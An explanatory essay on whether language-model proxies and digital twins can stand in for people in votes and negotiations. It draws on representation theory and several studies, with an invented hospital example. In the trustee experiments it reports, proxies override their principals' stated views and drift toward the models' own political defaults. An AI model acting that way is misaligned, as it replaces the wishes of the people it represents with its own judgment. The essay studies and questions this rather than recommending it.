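# Can a Language Model Represent a Person in Reaching an Agreement?

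## What representing someone means

To represent someone is to make them present, in some sense, where they are absent. Members of parliament do this for their voters, lawyers for their clients, and union officials for a workforce. In the past few years, researchers in computer science, philosophy and marketing have begun to try language models in this role. They give a model a description or record of a person and ask it what that person would accept. They repeat this for many people and combine the answers into a single result, such as a consensus statement or a rule that supposedly has everyone's agreement.

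A *proxy* is a language model set up to speak or decide for a particular person or group, its *principal*. A *simulated agreement* is a procedure in which proxies, instead of the people themselves, accept, reject or amend a proposed rule. Calling this an agreement assumes a good deal, since none of the people concerned has agreed to anything yet. Whether proxies can make up for that depends partly on how good the models are, and also on the much older question of what one party must be or do to represent another.

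### How a model comes to stand for a person

A language model is a neural network that developers train on a vast quantity of text. Lazar and Manuali (2024) explain in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that the first stage of training teaches the network to predict missing pieces of text, usually the next piece. Developers then train it further to summarise documents or hold conversations while following certain norms. This training is not tailored to any one person, so anyone who wants the model to represent someone in particular has to give it information about that person.

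The usual way to have a model represent someone is a *persona prompt*, which is text telling the model to answer as a person with stated traits or a stated history. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) gives an example that opens with a profile of the person or, in another version, a transcript of their past survey responses. The prompt then says "Please answer the following questions as if you were taking this survey" and lists the new questions, along with a machine-readable format for the answers. The model fills in the whole questionnaire at once, without the respondent's involvement. If the program cannot read the result, it sends the request again, up to ten times.

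Personas range from an age, a gender and a party to thousands of words. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) reserve the term *digital twin* for a model that works from one individual's real responses and has to answer new questions as that individual would. A model given only a few demographic facts represents a segment of the population. Researchers can combine digital twins into any group, but they can't recover individuals from a model of a segment.

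A twin can be built from a lot of information about a person. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe one project that used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans, about 6,500 words for each person, and another that asked 2,058 people more than 500 survey questions each. Their own twins draw on the German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey with over 900 answers per person in its 2023 round alone. They still say that no set of inputs captures a person fully and that every twin is a "lossy representation". They aim for a twin that is close enough to be useful.

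The information a builder gives a model also partly determines which version of a person it represents. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) made two digital twins of each participant and had both respond to advertising material, including mailers and commercials. One twin had only the participant's demographics, while the other also had an interview transcript and the participant's scores on scales of individual differences. The two could therefore disagree, which in market research is a problem of accuracy. If the twins had been voting, someone would have had to decide which one was entitled to the participant's vote.

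### Why anyone would want this

The idea of digital twins as political representatives goes back almost a decade, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), but it became easy to try only with recent models. Lazar and Manuali surveyed the projects that followed the launch of GPT-4 in early 2023 and found researchers using language models to summarise and aggregate public opinion, facilitate discussion, and represent individuals by predicting their judgments on proposals they had not seen. One team trained models on survey data from the 2022 Brazilian election to predict individuals' political preferences, aiming to let the models stand in for those people in a collective decision.

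The reason people most often give for using an agent is that they are busy. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *Habermolt* that an AI mediator can digest thousands of opinions, but the participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. They built a public website where an agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of the user's views, and joins deliberations while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion and ranks the candidate statements agents have proposed, and a voting method picks the statement with the broadest support across the rankings. At the time of their report, 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations. Users can correct or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, but they need not know about most of the deliberations it joins.

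Sometimes a model stands in for someone who is absent. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the opinions and critiques that members of small British discussion groups would have written. They define representation as making an individual's preferences present in a process through a proxy, and they consider a proxy good if the outcome is, on average, the same as it would have been with the person there.

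Contractualism is the family of moral theories on which the right rule is, roughly, the one that the people concerned would agree to under fair conditions. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate. Since that is generally infeasible, *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system simulate the negotiation, at least when the case is unusual and the stakes justify the computation. The paper's prompt instructs the model to list everyone involved, list the possible actions, and work out what they would agree to: "What would each person consent to if they were actually consulted?"

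In one of their test cases, a stranger offers a man more than a million dollars to do trivial damage to his neighbour's property, such as sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn. A rule against touching other people's property forbids this, but a simulated bargain permits it because the neighbour would surely accept a share of the money and forgive the damage. Models that followed the bargaining prompt gave the expected answer almost every time across several hundred cases. But the researchers wrote the expected answers themselves, based on what would benefit everybody, without consulting any actual neighbours. The experiment is good evidence that a model can reason this way when told to, but not much evidence about what any particular neighbour would accept.

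The prompt is also ambiguous in a way that matters a good deal for proxies. It asks what each person would consent to if consulted, but it also tells the model to assume that each bargainer has perfect information and unlimited time. A tired, half-informed neighbour might refuse an agreement that he would accept under those conditions, and the simulation would not count his refusal.

Some people cannot be consulted because they have not arrived yet, such as an employee who will start next spring under a rule adopted this autumn. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, lists several recent proposals to have AI represent perspectives that are missing from policy consultations, but he is wary of them. Lazar and Manuali are wary too, and want language models kept "well clear" of formal democratic decisions, though they see a use for them in the wider public conversation. *Large Language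 Models and Augmented Democracy* raises worries about privacy, manipulation and the loss of citizens' political skills, and proposes using digital twins that model political parties' records to aid human decisions.

### Rosa and the triage rule

In an invented example, a hospital group uses an AI triage assistant that reads patients' notes and vital signs and ranks the patients by urgency. Management wants a rule on what the assistant may tell staff. Under the draft, it may tell nurses which patient to see first, but only doctors may see the estimate behind the ranking, which is the chance that a patient will get worse in the next few hours. The rule affects 200 people, who cannot all meet because they work different shifts at different sites and some are on leave. Management therefore sets up a proxy for each of them and decides to adopt the rule if at least two thirds of the proxies, or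 134, assent.

One of the 200 is Rosa, a night nurse. She does not know that she has a proxy. It is a digital twin that draws on two staff surveys, her shift history and the notes of an appraisal interview. One weekday morning, while Rosa is asleep at home, the model receives this record, the draft rule and the question whether she would accept it. The output is yes, with the explanation that Rosa has complained in the past about too many alerts and the rule would leave her with fewer figures to deal with.

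Does it represent her?

### Pitkin's four views

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin gave the classic treatment of this question in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She approached it through the meaning of the word, which people use in very different ways. An attorney represents a client, a flag represents a country, and a sample of voters represents the electorate, but the flag does not act for anyone and the attorney need not be like the client. Pitkin sorted these uses into four "views" of representation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives each view's guiding question and its standard, if it has one, for judging a representative.

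On the formalistic view, representation depends on the institutional arrangements around a representative. These include *authorization*, the act or process by which a representative gets the standing to act for someone, and *accountability*, which covers the representative's duty to explain itself to the people it represents and their power to sanction or remove it. The view contains no standard for how well a representative behaves. On this view, a lazy member of parliament represents her constituents as fully as a diligent one if both were fairly elected and voters can remove them.

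Rosa's proxy does badly on this test. Management chose it, wrote its instructions and decided that its output would count as her vote. She cannot question or dismiss it, and only the party that wants the rule can. It is probably more accurate to call the hospital group the representative and the model its instrument, but Rosa never gave the hospital group her vote either. Still, campaigners and relatives often speak for others without being appointed, and they are not always wrong to do so. The proxy could still pass the other three tests.

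Descriptive representation depends on how accurately a representative resembles the people represented, whether in appearance, interests or certain experiences. A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery can represent a country in this sense, even though the country never elected its members.

If Rosa's digital twin gives the same survey answers she does, it resembles her in that respect but in very little else. It has never worked a night shift, and nothing happens to it if the rule turns out badly. Human representatives who give similar answers to the people they represent are normally in similar situations too, so there was seldom much reason to ask which similarity counts. The question matters for a proxy because it can share a person's answers without sharing their situation.

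The 200 proxies also have to resemble the 200 staff as a group, which means differing from one another about as much as the staff do. Flechtner reviewed 1,980 simulated discussions on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had debated. Each discussion had five AI agents, and the study used 11 configurations of leading models. Before discussion, each agent rated statements about the topic and ranked policies, as human members do. Measured by the average distance between responses, the AI groups had roughly one third of the diversity of the human assemblies. Discussion usually brings human views closer together, but it pushed the agents' views further apart, and personas did not restore the human pattern. The agents were not twins of actual individuals, so the figure can't be applied directly to the hospital. Still, if all 200 proxies run on one model, their votes may reflect considerably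 fewer than 200 distinct opinions.

Symbolic representation concerns what a representative means to the people it stands for, as a monarch may stand for a nation. The standard is how far those people accept it. Rosa has not heard of her proxy, so she has not yet responded to it. Suppose management announces the scheme with a cheerful video, and most of the staff, including Rosa, rather like it. The proxy now does well on the symbolic view, though its outputs have not changed. Rosa's acceptance is a real fact about her relation to the proxy, but it is not evidence of whether the proxy's yes was a good one.

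Substantive representation concerns what a representative does on behalf of the people represented. The test is whether the representative advances policies that serve their interests, and how well the outcomes serve those interests. Theorists disagree about whether a person's interests are whatever she says she wants or something others can assess. This disagreement is closely related to the old dispute over whether a representative should be a delegate, who follows the principal's expressed views, or a trustee, who makes its own judgment of the principal's interests.

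On this view, whether the proxy represented Rosa depends on how the rule affects her work. Perhaps the estimates would only distract her, and the proxy served her well by saying yes. But perhaps one doctor covers four wards at night, and a nurse who can say that a patient has a 40 percent chance of deteriorating will get that doctor to come sooner than a nurse who can say only that the patient is first on a list. In that case the rule takes away estimates she needs, and the proxy's yes went against her interests even though it was based on a real complaint of hers about alerts.

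In Pitkin's own account, what a representative does "must be in his principal's interest" but must also be responsive to the principal's wishes. The representative need not carry out those wishes literally, so long as they are "potentially there and potentially relevant". Pitkin thinks of the principal as someone who is capable of action and judgment and does not object to what the representative does in his name. Rosa is capable of judgment, and her record contains some of her past wishes. But if she changed her mind on the way home from her shift, the proxy had no way to receive that change before the count.

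### When the views disagree

Pitkin saw that these views can require contradictory things of one representative, and she called the concept paradoxical for that reason. For example, a mayor who grew up in the poorest part of town, won her election fairly and is adored there might close its only clinic for no good reason. She represents her old neighbours formally, descriptively and symbolically, but fails them on the substantive view. A retired judge from another country might then take up their case unasked and get the clinic reopened. The judge was not elected, does not resemble them and may not be popular with them, but serves their interests.

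Rosa's proxy can also represent her in one sense but not the other. If the rule happens to suit her, the proxy served her interests without having any authority from her. If Rosa had chosen and instructed the proxy herself and could switch it off at any time, but it agreed to a rule that made her nights more dangerous, the representation would be formally sound but bad in substance.

Pitkin thought that people could settle some of their quarrels about representatives by saying which view of representation they have in mind. In the hospital, for example, management may report that the twins match staff survey answers nine times out of ten, and the union may reply that no member of staff gave a twin her vote. Both statements can be true, because management is talking about resemblance and the union about authorization. A better model would improve the resemblance but would not supply the authorization,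 so to that extent the dispute isn't technical. Recognizing this doesn't settle which view should govern a rule like this one, and possibly no single view should.

Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (2019) separates two senses of the verb "to represent". In one, somebody acts for others, as elected members do for their voters. In the other, a picture represents what it depicts. German uses *vertreten* for the first and *darstellen* for the second. Fossen also stresses that a picture always portrays its subject *as* something. The twin portrays Rosa as a nurse with too many alerts. Given other documents, such as her emails to the ward manager about slow doctors, the same model might have portrayed her as a nurse who wants more information, and its output might have been no.

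A digital twin by itself is a representation in the second sense, a portrait that can answer questions. The hospital treats it as a representative in the first sense when it counts the portrait's answer as Rosa's vote, and the portrait's accuracy alone does not justify this. An impostor who knows all of Rosa's opinions still doesn't represent her, whereas her lawyer does even if he misremembers half of them. Accuracy is still relevant, because a proxy that bore no relation to what Rosa thinks or needs would be a poor representative however she got it. So it matters how much of her the portrait has to get right, and which parts.

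## What a proxy has to get right

Suppose the hospital offers to improve Rosa's proxy before the next vote and asks the staff what it should get right. One nurse wants it to give the answers Rosa would give. A colleague cares only that the rule comes out as it would have if Rosa had taken part. A porter wants it to argue from Rosa's own reasons, because management reads the explanations as well as the votes. These are an answer standard, an outcome standard and a reason standard.

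Each standard suits some situations. A pollster wants a proxy to give the answers the person would give. Someone who sends a lawyer to negotiate cares mostly about the settlement, and doesn't expect the lawyer to talk like her. A patient who asks his sister to talk to the surgeons wants her to tell them what he is afraid of, because they may be able to offer something nobody has thought of yet. A proxy that meets one standard often meets the others, but not always.

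### When a proxy is equivalent to a person

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend a precise version of the outcome standard. In their account, the *participants* are the people taking part in a decision. Each has preferences over the possible outcomes and a behaviour, which is the probability of each thing they might say or do at every point in the process. A *mechanism* determines the next situation from the situation so far and what the participants have just done. A vote count is a mechanism, and so is a chair who redrafts a motion after hearing objections. The final situation is the outcome, and a participant's *payoff* is a number for how much they value it.

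A proxy passes the strictest test of equivalence to Rosa if, in any situation, it says each thing with the same probability as she would. Jarrett and colleagues call such a proxy a digital clone, and they think cloning is both too strong and too weak a test. It is too strong because some features of what people say don't affect the decision. If Rosa leaves out her apostrophes, her proxy doesn't have to. It is too weak because participants and mechanisms respond to each other, so small errors in a proxy's remarks could build up over several rounds until the discussion ends somewhere Rosa would never have taken it. A perfect clone would also produce the right outcomes, as they prove, so this second complaint applies only to imperfect clones, which any real proxy will be.

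A second test applies to transitions, the single steps of the process. The proxy passes if putting it in Rosa's place never changes the expected score one step later, for any way of scoring the point a discussion has reached and any mechanism in some agreed set. Jarrett and colleagues find this too demanding as well, because the score can depend on things the mechanism ignores. Their proof uses a score that depends only on an irrelevant feature of the next remark, which could be its use of apostrophes. Rosa and her proxy get different scores, although the decision would have been the same.

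So they prefer to compare the process from start to finish. A proxy represents Rosa if the expected payoffs at the end are the same with the proxy as with her. Real proxies will only come close, and the paper measures how far off they are by the worst case. Simplified to one person and one way of valuing outcomes, the measure is

gap = max over τ in T of | E[payoff with Rosa, under τ] − E[payoff with proxy, under τ] |

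where τ is a mechanism, T is the set of mechanisms under consideration and E is the average over everything that might happen. A smaller gap means a better representative. Because the formula compares averages, a proxy could get Rosa a much better rule half the time and a much worse one the other half and still have no gap. The full definition can rule this out by requiring a match under many payoff functions, including some that are sensitive to the spread.

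This definition has the advantage of letting the proxy differ from the person wherever the difference is harmless. The proxy has to reproduce a feature of what people say accurately only if some mechanism in T responds to that feature, so adding a mechanism to T can add to what the proxy must get right.

### The consensus experiment

To find out whether a model could be trained to this standard, Jarrett and colleagues used records of small groups in the United Kingdom discussing political questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each group had three to five members, who never saw one another's contributions. They wrote their opinions, and a mediator, a language model with 70 billion parameters, turned these into a draft consensus statement. Each member critiqued the draft, and the mediator revised it. The dataset covers 1,662 of these episodes, with 2,290 participants.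 The researchers kept 330 episodes for testing, and no person or question appeared in both the training and the test data.

The proxies did only one step, the written critique. They worked from the question, the draft, what the participant had written in other debates, and the participant's own opinion on the question. Having that opinion makes the task much easier than the hospital's, because a proxy that has just read someone's opinion of a wealth tax only has to work out how that person would react to a summary. Rosa's proxy has nothing from her about the triage rule.

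The researchers trained two models on the real critiques, one with 1 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, and compared them with untrained versions. In the wealth tax debate, one participant had written that some form of the tax should be mandatory, but that wealthy people would leave the country if it was too severe. The small trained model's critique agreed with the draft and praised its nuance. The large trained model's critique also agreed, but kept the reservation about people leaving. The untrained models' critiques strayed into questioning whether the tax was needed.

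To measure outcomes, the researchers replaced one participant's critique, or everyone's, with model-written ones and ran the mediator again. The estimated payoffs fell significantly with critiques from untrained models, but little or not at all with critiques from trained ones. A much larger model also compared each new statement with the one based on the real critiques. When only one critique changed, the choice of proxy made little difference to its ratings, and the gap between the small untrained model and the best possible score was 13 percent. When all the critiques changed, the gap was 30 percent, and the large trained model did notably better than the rest.

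Jarrett and colleagues suspect that the first gap is small because the mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. This is a reason for some caution about the outcome standard, since a bad proxy can pass when its input has little effect on the result. A large vote has the same problem. The triage rule needs 134 yes votes out of 200, so Rosa's vote matters only if exactly 133 of the others say yes. Suppose the chance of that is 2 percent, and Rosa values a good result at 10 and a bad one at 0. Then a proxy that always votes against her wishes lowers her average result by only 0.2 points, and by this measure it represents her almost perfectly. It does much worse if T also includes a vote in a committee of five. This is why the formula takes the worst case over T, but the experiment tried only one mediator.

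No participants judged the new statements. One model wrote the critiques, another wrote the consensus, and a third, with 1 billion parameters, predicted how strongly each person would agree with it. Those predictions served as the payoffs. The researchers acknowledge that human endorsement would be the most solid test and call for it in future work.

The models are also old. Jarrett and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2023, and their proxies were variants of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. Current models would probably write better critiques, so the experiment is best read as an early demonstration that the approach is feasible, though its definitions are less dated. The researchers say they mean the proxies for simulation, such as testing a decision procedure before using it on real people, and do not advocate them as substitutes for human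 accountability.

### The same vote for a different reason

In a variation on Rosa's story, her proxy rejects the triage rule, explaining that she has complained about too many alerts and that a ranking of patients on her screen would be one more thing to look at. Rosa would also reject the rule, but because she wants the risk estimates, which help her persuade the one doctor on duty to come quickly.

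If the hospital only counts votes, Rosa's no and the proxy's no have the same effect on the total. The proxy therefore meets the answer and outcome standards and fails only the reason standard.

But suppose that, when the vote fails, the hospital has a program redraft the rule to meet the objections. The proxy's objection leads to a version in which nurses see the ranking only if they ask for it. Rosa's would have led to a version in which night nurses can see the estimates. She now has a rule that is worse for her than the one she would have rejected, and her own proxy's objection helped to produce it. The proxy is equivalent to Rosa when the hospital counts votes but not when it redrafts the rule, so equivalence holds only relative to a set of procedures. Evidence that proxies work for a yes/no vote doesn't show that they will work for negotiating the wording.

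How closely AI votes reproduce a group's decision depends partly on how the votes are counted. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) had language models vote in place of real voters, using data from US national elections and from a 2023 campaign in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend part of the public budget. It measured agreement as the share of pairwise comparisons between options that came out the same. In the actual Aarau vote, which had many projects on the ballot, the AI ballots agreed with those of the individuals they stood for less than 6 percent of the time. The collective results were much closer, with agreement averaging 69.9 percent under two proportional methods. One of these, equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget, which can go only to projects that voter supported. Agreement was considerably lower under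 a simpler method that funds the most popular projects until the money runs out. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes overlap easier, but its advantage remained when Majumdar and colleagues compared equal numbers of winners.

This is good news for a city that wants a reliable result from a low turnout. The benefit is less clear for a resident whose AI voter chose projects she didn't care for, even if errors by other people's AI voters happened to cancel out its mistake. AI voters can meet the outcome standard for the electorate as a whole and still give her very little evidence of how well her own proxy represents her.

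Knowing a person's reasons may help a proxy predict their answers, but it may not be enough. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, participants and their digital twins explained their reactions to advertising, and a language model rated how alike their reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. Each extra point was associated with an increase of 0.085 in the accuracy of the twin's ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, and of 0.338 in the agreement between its rankings and the person's, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when the researchers gave a twin the participant's own explanation of the item it had to judge, agreement on the rankings still reached only 0.611. Two people can have the same considerations in mind and weigh them differently, so Rosa's proxy could know everything she has said about the estimates and still misjudge how much she would give up for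 them.

People's accounts of their own reasons are not fully reliable either. Voters in a secret ballot don't have to give reasons, and many would struggle to. In the advertising study, people's explanations of their reactions to images and videos were more intuitive than their twins' explanations, which tended to sound carefully analyzed. A proxy that always gives a considered reason may misrepresent a person who just disliked the picture.

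A proxy can also give reasons typical of people like its principal instead of the principal's own. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), one study asked people and their digital twins about fees and fee regulation. The twins matched the average human response fairly well, but conservatism was more strongly linked to opposing regulation among the twins than among the people. The researchers suggest that the models rely on dominant associations in their training text, such as conservatism with free markets. A conservative who supports a particular regulation because of her own bank's charges would then have a proxy that could argue fluently against it.

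Whether this matters depends again on how the reasons are used. Citizens' assemblies exist partly so that people can explain themselves to one another, and the Deliberative Reason Index takes this into account. Flechtner calculates it from his groups' ratings of considerations and rankings of policies, comparing how similar each pair of members' ratings are with how similar their rankings are. The index is 1 when the two always correspond, so that people who think alike about the considerations also prefer the same policies. A group whose members disagree can still score highly, while a group that agrees on a policy for unrelated reasons will score lower. Replacing Rosa with a proxy that has the right vote but the wrong reason would therefore change the index, even though the vote stayed the same.

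The three standards are therefore closer than they first appear. If T contains only vote counts, a proxy meets the outcome standard by getting the vote right. If T includes procedures whose results depend on people's reasons, the proxy must also get the reasons right, to the extent that they affect the results. If T includes procedures whose results depend on every detail of what a person says, the proxy must be nearly a clone. So the hospital can't sensibly say how good its proxies are until it has decided how it will use what they say.

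### Lucky matches

Whatever procedure is used, a proxy can also match a person's view by coincidence. Suppose the hospital's supplier cut corners, and the proxy ignores Rosa's record. It votes no because the underlying model tends to oppose withholding medical information from nurses, and it gives this as its reason. Rosa happens to oppose the rule for almost the same reason, so the outcome will be the same as if she had taken part, whether the hospital counts votes or redrafts the rule. But the proxy would have said the same thing if Rosa had been delighted with the rule.

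Gilens (2015), in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, distinguishes a group's influence over policy from policy that happens to match what the group wants. He argues that middle-income Americans often get the policies they favour because richer people favour them too. He quotes his earlier work with Benjamin Page, which described ordinary citizens in such cases as "coincident beneficiaries rather than causes of the victory". Whether they have so little influence is disputed, and Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that the finding rests on a statistical mistake. But the distinction doesn't depend on that finding, because a person can get what she wants without her preference having made any difference.

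To exclude lucky matches, a standard for proxies must require that if Rosa's view had been different, the proxy's answer would have differed in the corresponding way. Jarrett and colleagues' definition doesn't require this. Under it, a proxy must do as well as Rosa when the mechanism changes, but her preferences stay fixed, so the supplier's proxy can pass.

Nobody can rerun the morning of the vote with a different Rosa, so any test of the condition has to be indirect. One test is whether differences between people show up as differences between their proxies. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), a group of twins closely reproduced the framing effect, which is people's tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. But after statistical adjustment, the correlation between individual people and their own twins was close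 to zero, so a twin's response carried almost no information about its own principal. Some of this may be due to noise in the human answers, since a twin can't predict the random part of a person's answers.

A more direct method is to remove the person from the prompt. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) asked models to choose between design alternatives, first with detailed personas of the original participants and then with generic personas that had no features. The preferences were very similar. If Rosa's proxy votes the same way without her name, surveys and appraisal, her view probably didn't produce the vote. But the study compared whole distributions of answers, so individual answers could have changed even though the distributions were similar.

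*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang 2026) tested something very close to the counterfactual condition. It took real conversations in which a chatbot had either challenged or endorsed a user's stated position, and had models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements, while one simulator built on a GPT model pushed back after 27.1 percent of each. When the chatbot challenged the user, this simulator disputed the challenge 21 percent of the time if the chatbot was right and 49 percent if it was wrong. For real users, the figures were 19 and 24 percent. The simulator responded to its own judgment of the facts, where a real user would have responded to an attack on her opinion. However, another GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came close to real users, so this is a fault of particular proxies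 and not of language models in general.

People also change their minds, and a proxy should then change with them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), six models did badly at this when they had to simulate both a person's initial view and the later one. They had each participant's demographics, personality traits and familiarity with the topic, but not the participant's actual initial view, and their simulated changes differed significantly from the real ones. Rosa's proxy would be in roughly the same position if the hospital held a debate before the vote, because it would have to guess both her initial view and how far the debate moved her.

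It would be unreasonable to expect a proxy to track every change of mind. If Rosa changes her mind on the bus and tells nobody, her sister couldn't report it either, and we wouldn't usually call her sister a bad representative for that. A fairer condition covers the changes that Rosa has expressed, or would have expressed if given the chance. Whoever sets up the proxy is then partly responsible for giving her that chance. Staff surveys and an appraisal interview reveal only the changes of mind that management thought to ask about.

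## Following a person's views or judging their interests

Suppose the hospital gave Rosa a proxy that followed every view she expressed, including each change of mind. If she opposed the triage rule because she had misread it, the proxy would oppose it too. A delegate follows the principal's views even when they are mistaken, while a trustee judges the principal's interests for itself and may act against those views. Political theorists were debating whether a representative should be a delegate or a trustee long before anyone could build such a proxy.

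### Burke and the voters of Bristol

The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given on 3 November 1774, after the city had elected him to Parliament. His fellow member had just told the voters that their instructions should bind the people they elect. Burke disagreed. He said that a representative should give great weight to voters' wishes and put their interests before his own comfort, but that he "betrays, instead of serving" them if he gives up his own judgment to follow their opinion.

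Burke argued that voters who issue binding instructions decide a question before anyone has debated it, and may do so 300 miles from the people who hear the arguments. He also argued that Parliament serves the whole nation, so the member for Bristol should not promote a local interest that plainly harms everyone else.

The argument about the nation gives a proxy no reason to overrule Rosa for her own good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thinks the usual contrast between delegates and trustees combines several questions, including whose good a representative aims at and whose judgment it relies on. A lawyer may aim only at her client's good and still use her own judgment about how to achieve it. The trustee proxies discussed below do the same.

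The argument about deliberation applies more directly to proxies, because people change their minds during a discussion. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. When participants joined a discussion with AI agents themselves, their preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points. When an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them, their budgets still moved by 13.9 points. A proxy that held to a person's initial budget would often have ended up arguing for one the person no longer wanted. Some of this movement may be ordinary inconsistency in how people fill in a budget. Even if the rest reflects people responding to arguments, a trustee responding in their place might reach a different budget.

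Defenders of the mandate, on the other side, hold that voters send a representative to do something they could have done themselves, so the representative should serve the voters' purpose. James Madison, who is most often linked with this position, also warned that "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". Burke was less worried about this. Pitkin's chapter on Burke describes him as believing in a natural elite that could discover what was best for the nation, and as thinking most people incapable of governing themselves. A voter who doesn't share that belief needs some other reason to think that the trustee's judgment is better than her own.

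Pitkin describes stricter and looser kinds of mandate. Under the strictest, a representative acts only on explicit instructions. Under a more moderate one, the representative consults the voters before doing anything new or controversial, then does as they wish or resigns. A looser kind lets the representative do what he thinks the voters would want until they tell him otherwise. The hospital's proxies resemble this last kind, except that the staff have no way to tell them otherwise.

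Pitkin thought each side was right about part of what representation means. She imagines representing Jones, a man who is bad with figures, at a financial conference. If Jones went himself, he would probably make the wrong decision, and his representative can't have a duty to do the same. So a representative needs some independence. But the people represented must also, in some sense, be acting through the representative, so there must be "no serious persistent conflict" between them. A representative who stays in conflict with people's wishes owes them a good reason based on their interests.

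This rules out both a representative who only repeats the person's views and one who never listens, but it leaves many possibilities in between. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Pitkin never adequately explains how to identify people's interests. Anyone who wants to build a trustee proxy needs a procedure for doing that.

### An experiment with invented voters

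Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tried one such procedure in *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025), published in final form in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans (39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents). One of them, Carlos Ramirez, is a 29-year-old manager from San Diego who attends a Protestant church and plays in a local soccer league.

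The voters considered ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as keeping fluoride in the water supply. Each policy also had a rephrased version, so that a yes to one was roughly a no to the other. The researchers asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku whether they would support each policy, without mentioning a voter in the prompt, and treated the answers as the models' default stances. The defaults leaned liberal on the contested policies and almost always matched the experts on the other five.

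For the delegate votes, the models read a biography and predicted the person's vote. The five versions of the prompt ranged from "How would this person vote on the given issue?" to an instruction to vote as the person's proxy.

The trustee prompts asked how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version the model gave a short-term and a long-term score for each possibility, and the researchers combined them:

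U(yes) = α × short-term score for yes + (1 − α) × long-term score for yes

U(no) = α × short-term score for no + (1 − α) × long-term score for no

The trustee votes yes if U(yes) is larger. Here α is the weight on the short term, from 0 to 1. In the other version the model gave six scores, one for each five-year period over 30 years, and the total was

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

In this formula a high α favours the long term, because it shrinks the later scores less.

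The choice of α can change the trustee's vote. In one example, Maria is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents, and the policy is universal healthcare. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote no because of her views on the role of government. As a trustee, it scored a yes vote at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote at 75 and 50. With α at 0.8 in the short-versus-long formula, yes totals 58 and no totals 70, so the trustee votes no. With α at 0.2, the totals are 67 and 55, so it votes yes. The vote changes when α passes 0.5, and Maria's biography doesn't determine what α should be.

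The table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's own default stance. The trustee here gives most weight to the long term. The rows for voter groups show averages across the models.

| | Delegate | Trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Republican voters | 19% | 62% |
| Independent voters | 78% | 81% |
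| Democratic voters | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

All four models moved towards their defaults, and Republican and lower-income voters accounted for much of the movement. Every model favoured more immigration by default, and average support for it across the models rose from 59 percent among delegates to 92 percent among trustees. The rise was smaller for Claude Sonnet (59 to 77 percent) than for GPT-4o mini (64 to 100 percent).

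On the policies with expert consensus, the same tendency usually brought votes closer to the experts. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. Across these policies, agreement with the experts rose from 68 to 87 percent for Republican voters and from 79 to 88 percent for low-income voters. GPT-4o mini's trustee votes, however, agreed with the experts less often on average than its delegate votes. As a trustee, it favoured both raising tariffs, in 97 percent of votes, and keeping them low, in 100 percent. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model was not capable enough to produce reliable scores.

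### Why the votes moved

Fulay and colleagues conclude that a model asked to judge someone's long-term interests relies on its own assumptions. That is plausible, but the prompts also asked different questions. The delegate prompts asked how a person would vote, while the trustee prompts asked what the person would gain, and people often vote on principle. Another invented Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. GPT-4o predicted that she would vote against a universal state pension because she believes in self-reliance, but judged that the pension would make her better off. Both could be correct. Some of the shift among low-income voters may therefore reflect real benefits to them from pensions or housing rather than bias in the model. This explanation works less well for immigration, where it is much harder to see how nearly everyone would gain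 personally.

The improvement on the consensus policies is also weaker evidence for trustees than it looks, because the models' defaults already agreed with the experts there. A trustee that drifted towards its default would have improved as well. To separate judgment from drift, an experiment would need cases in which the model's default is wrong and the information about the person contradicts it.

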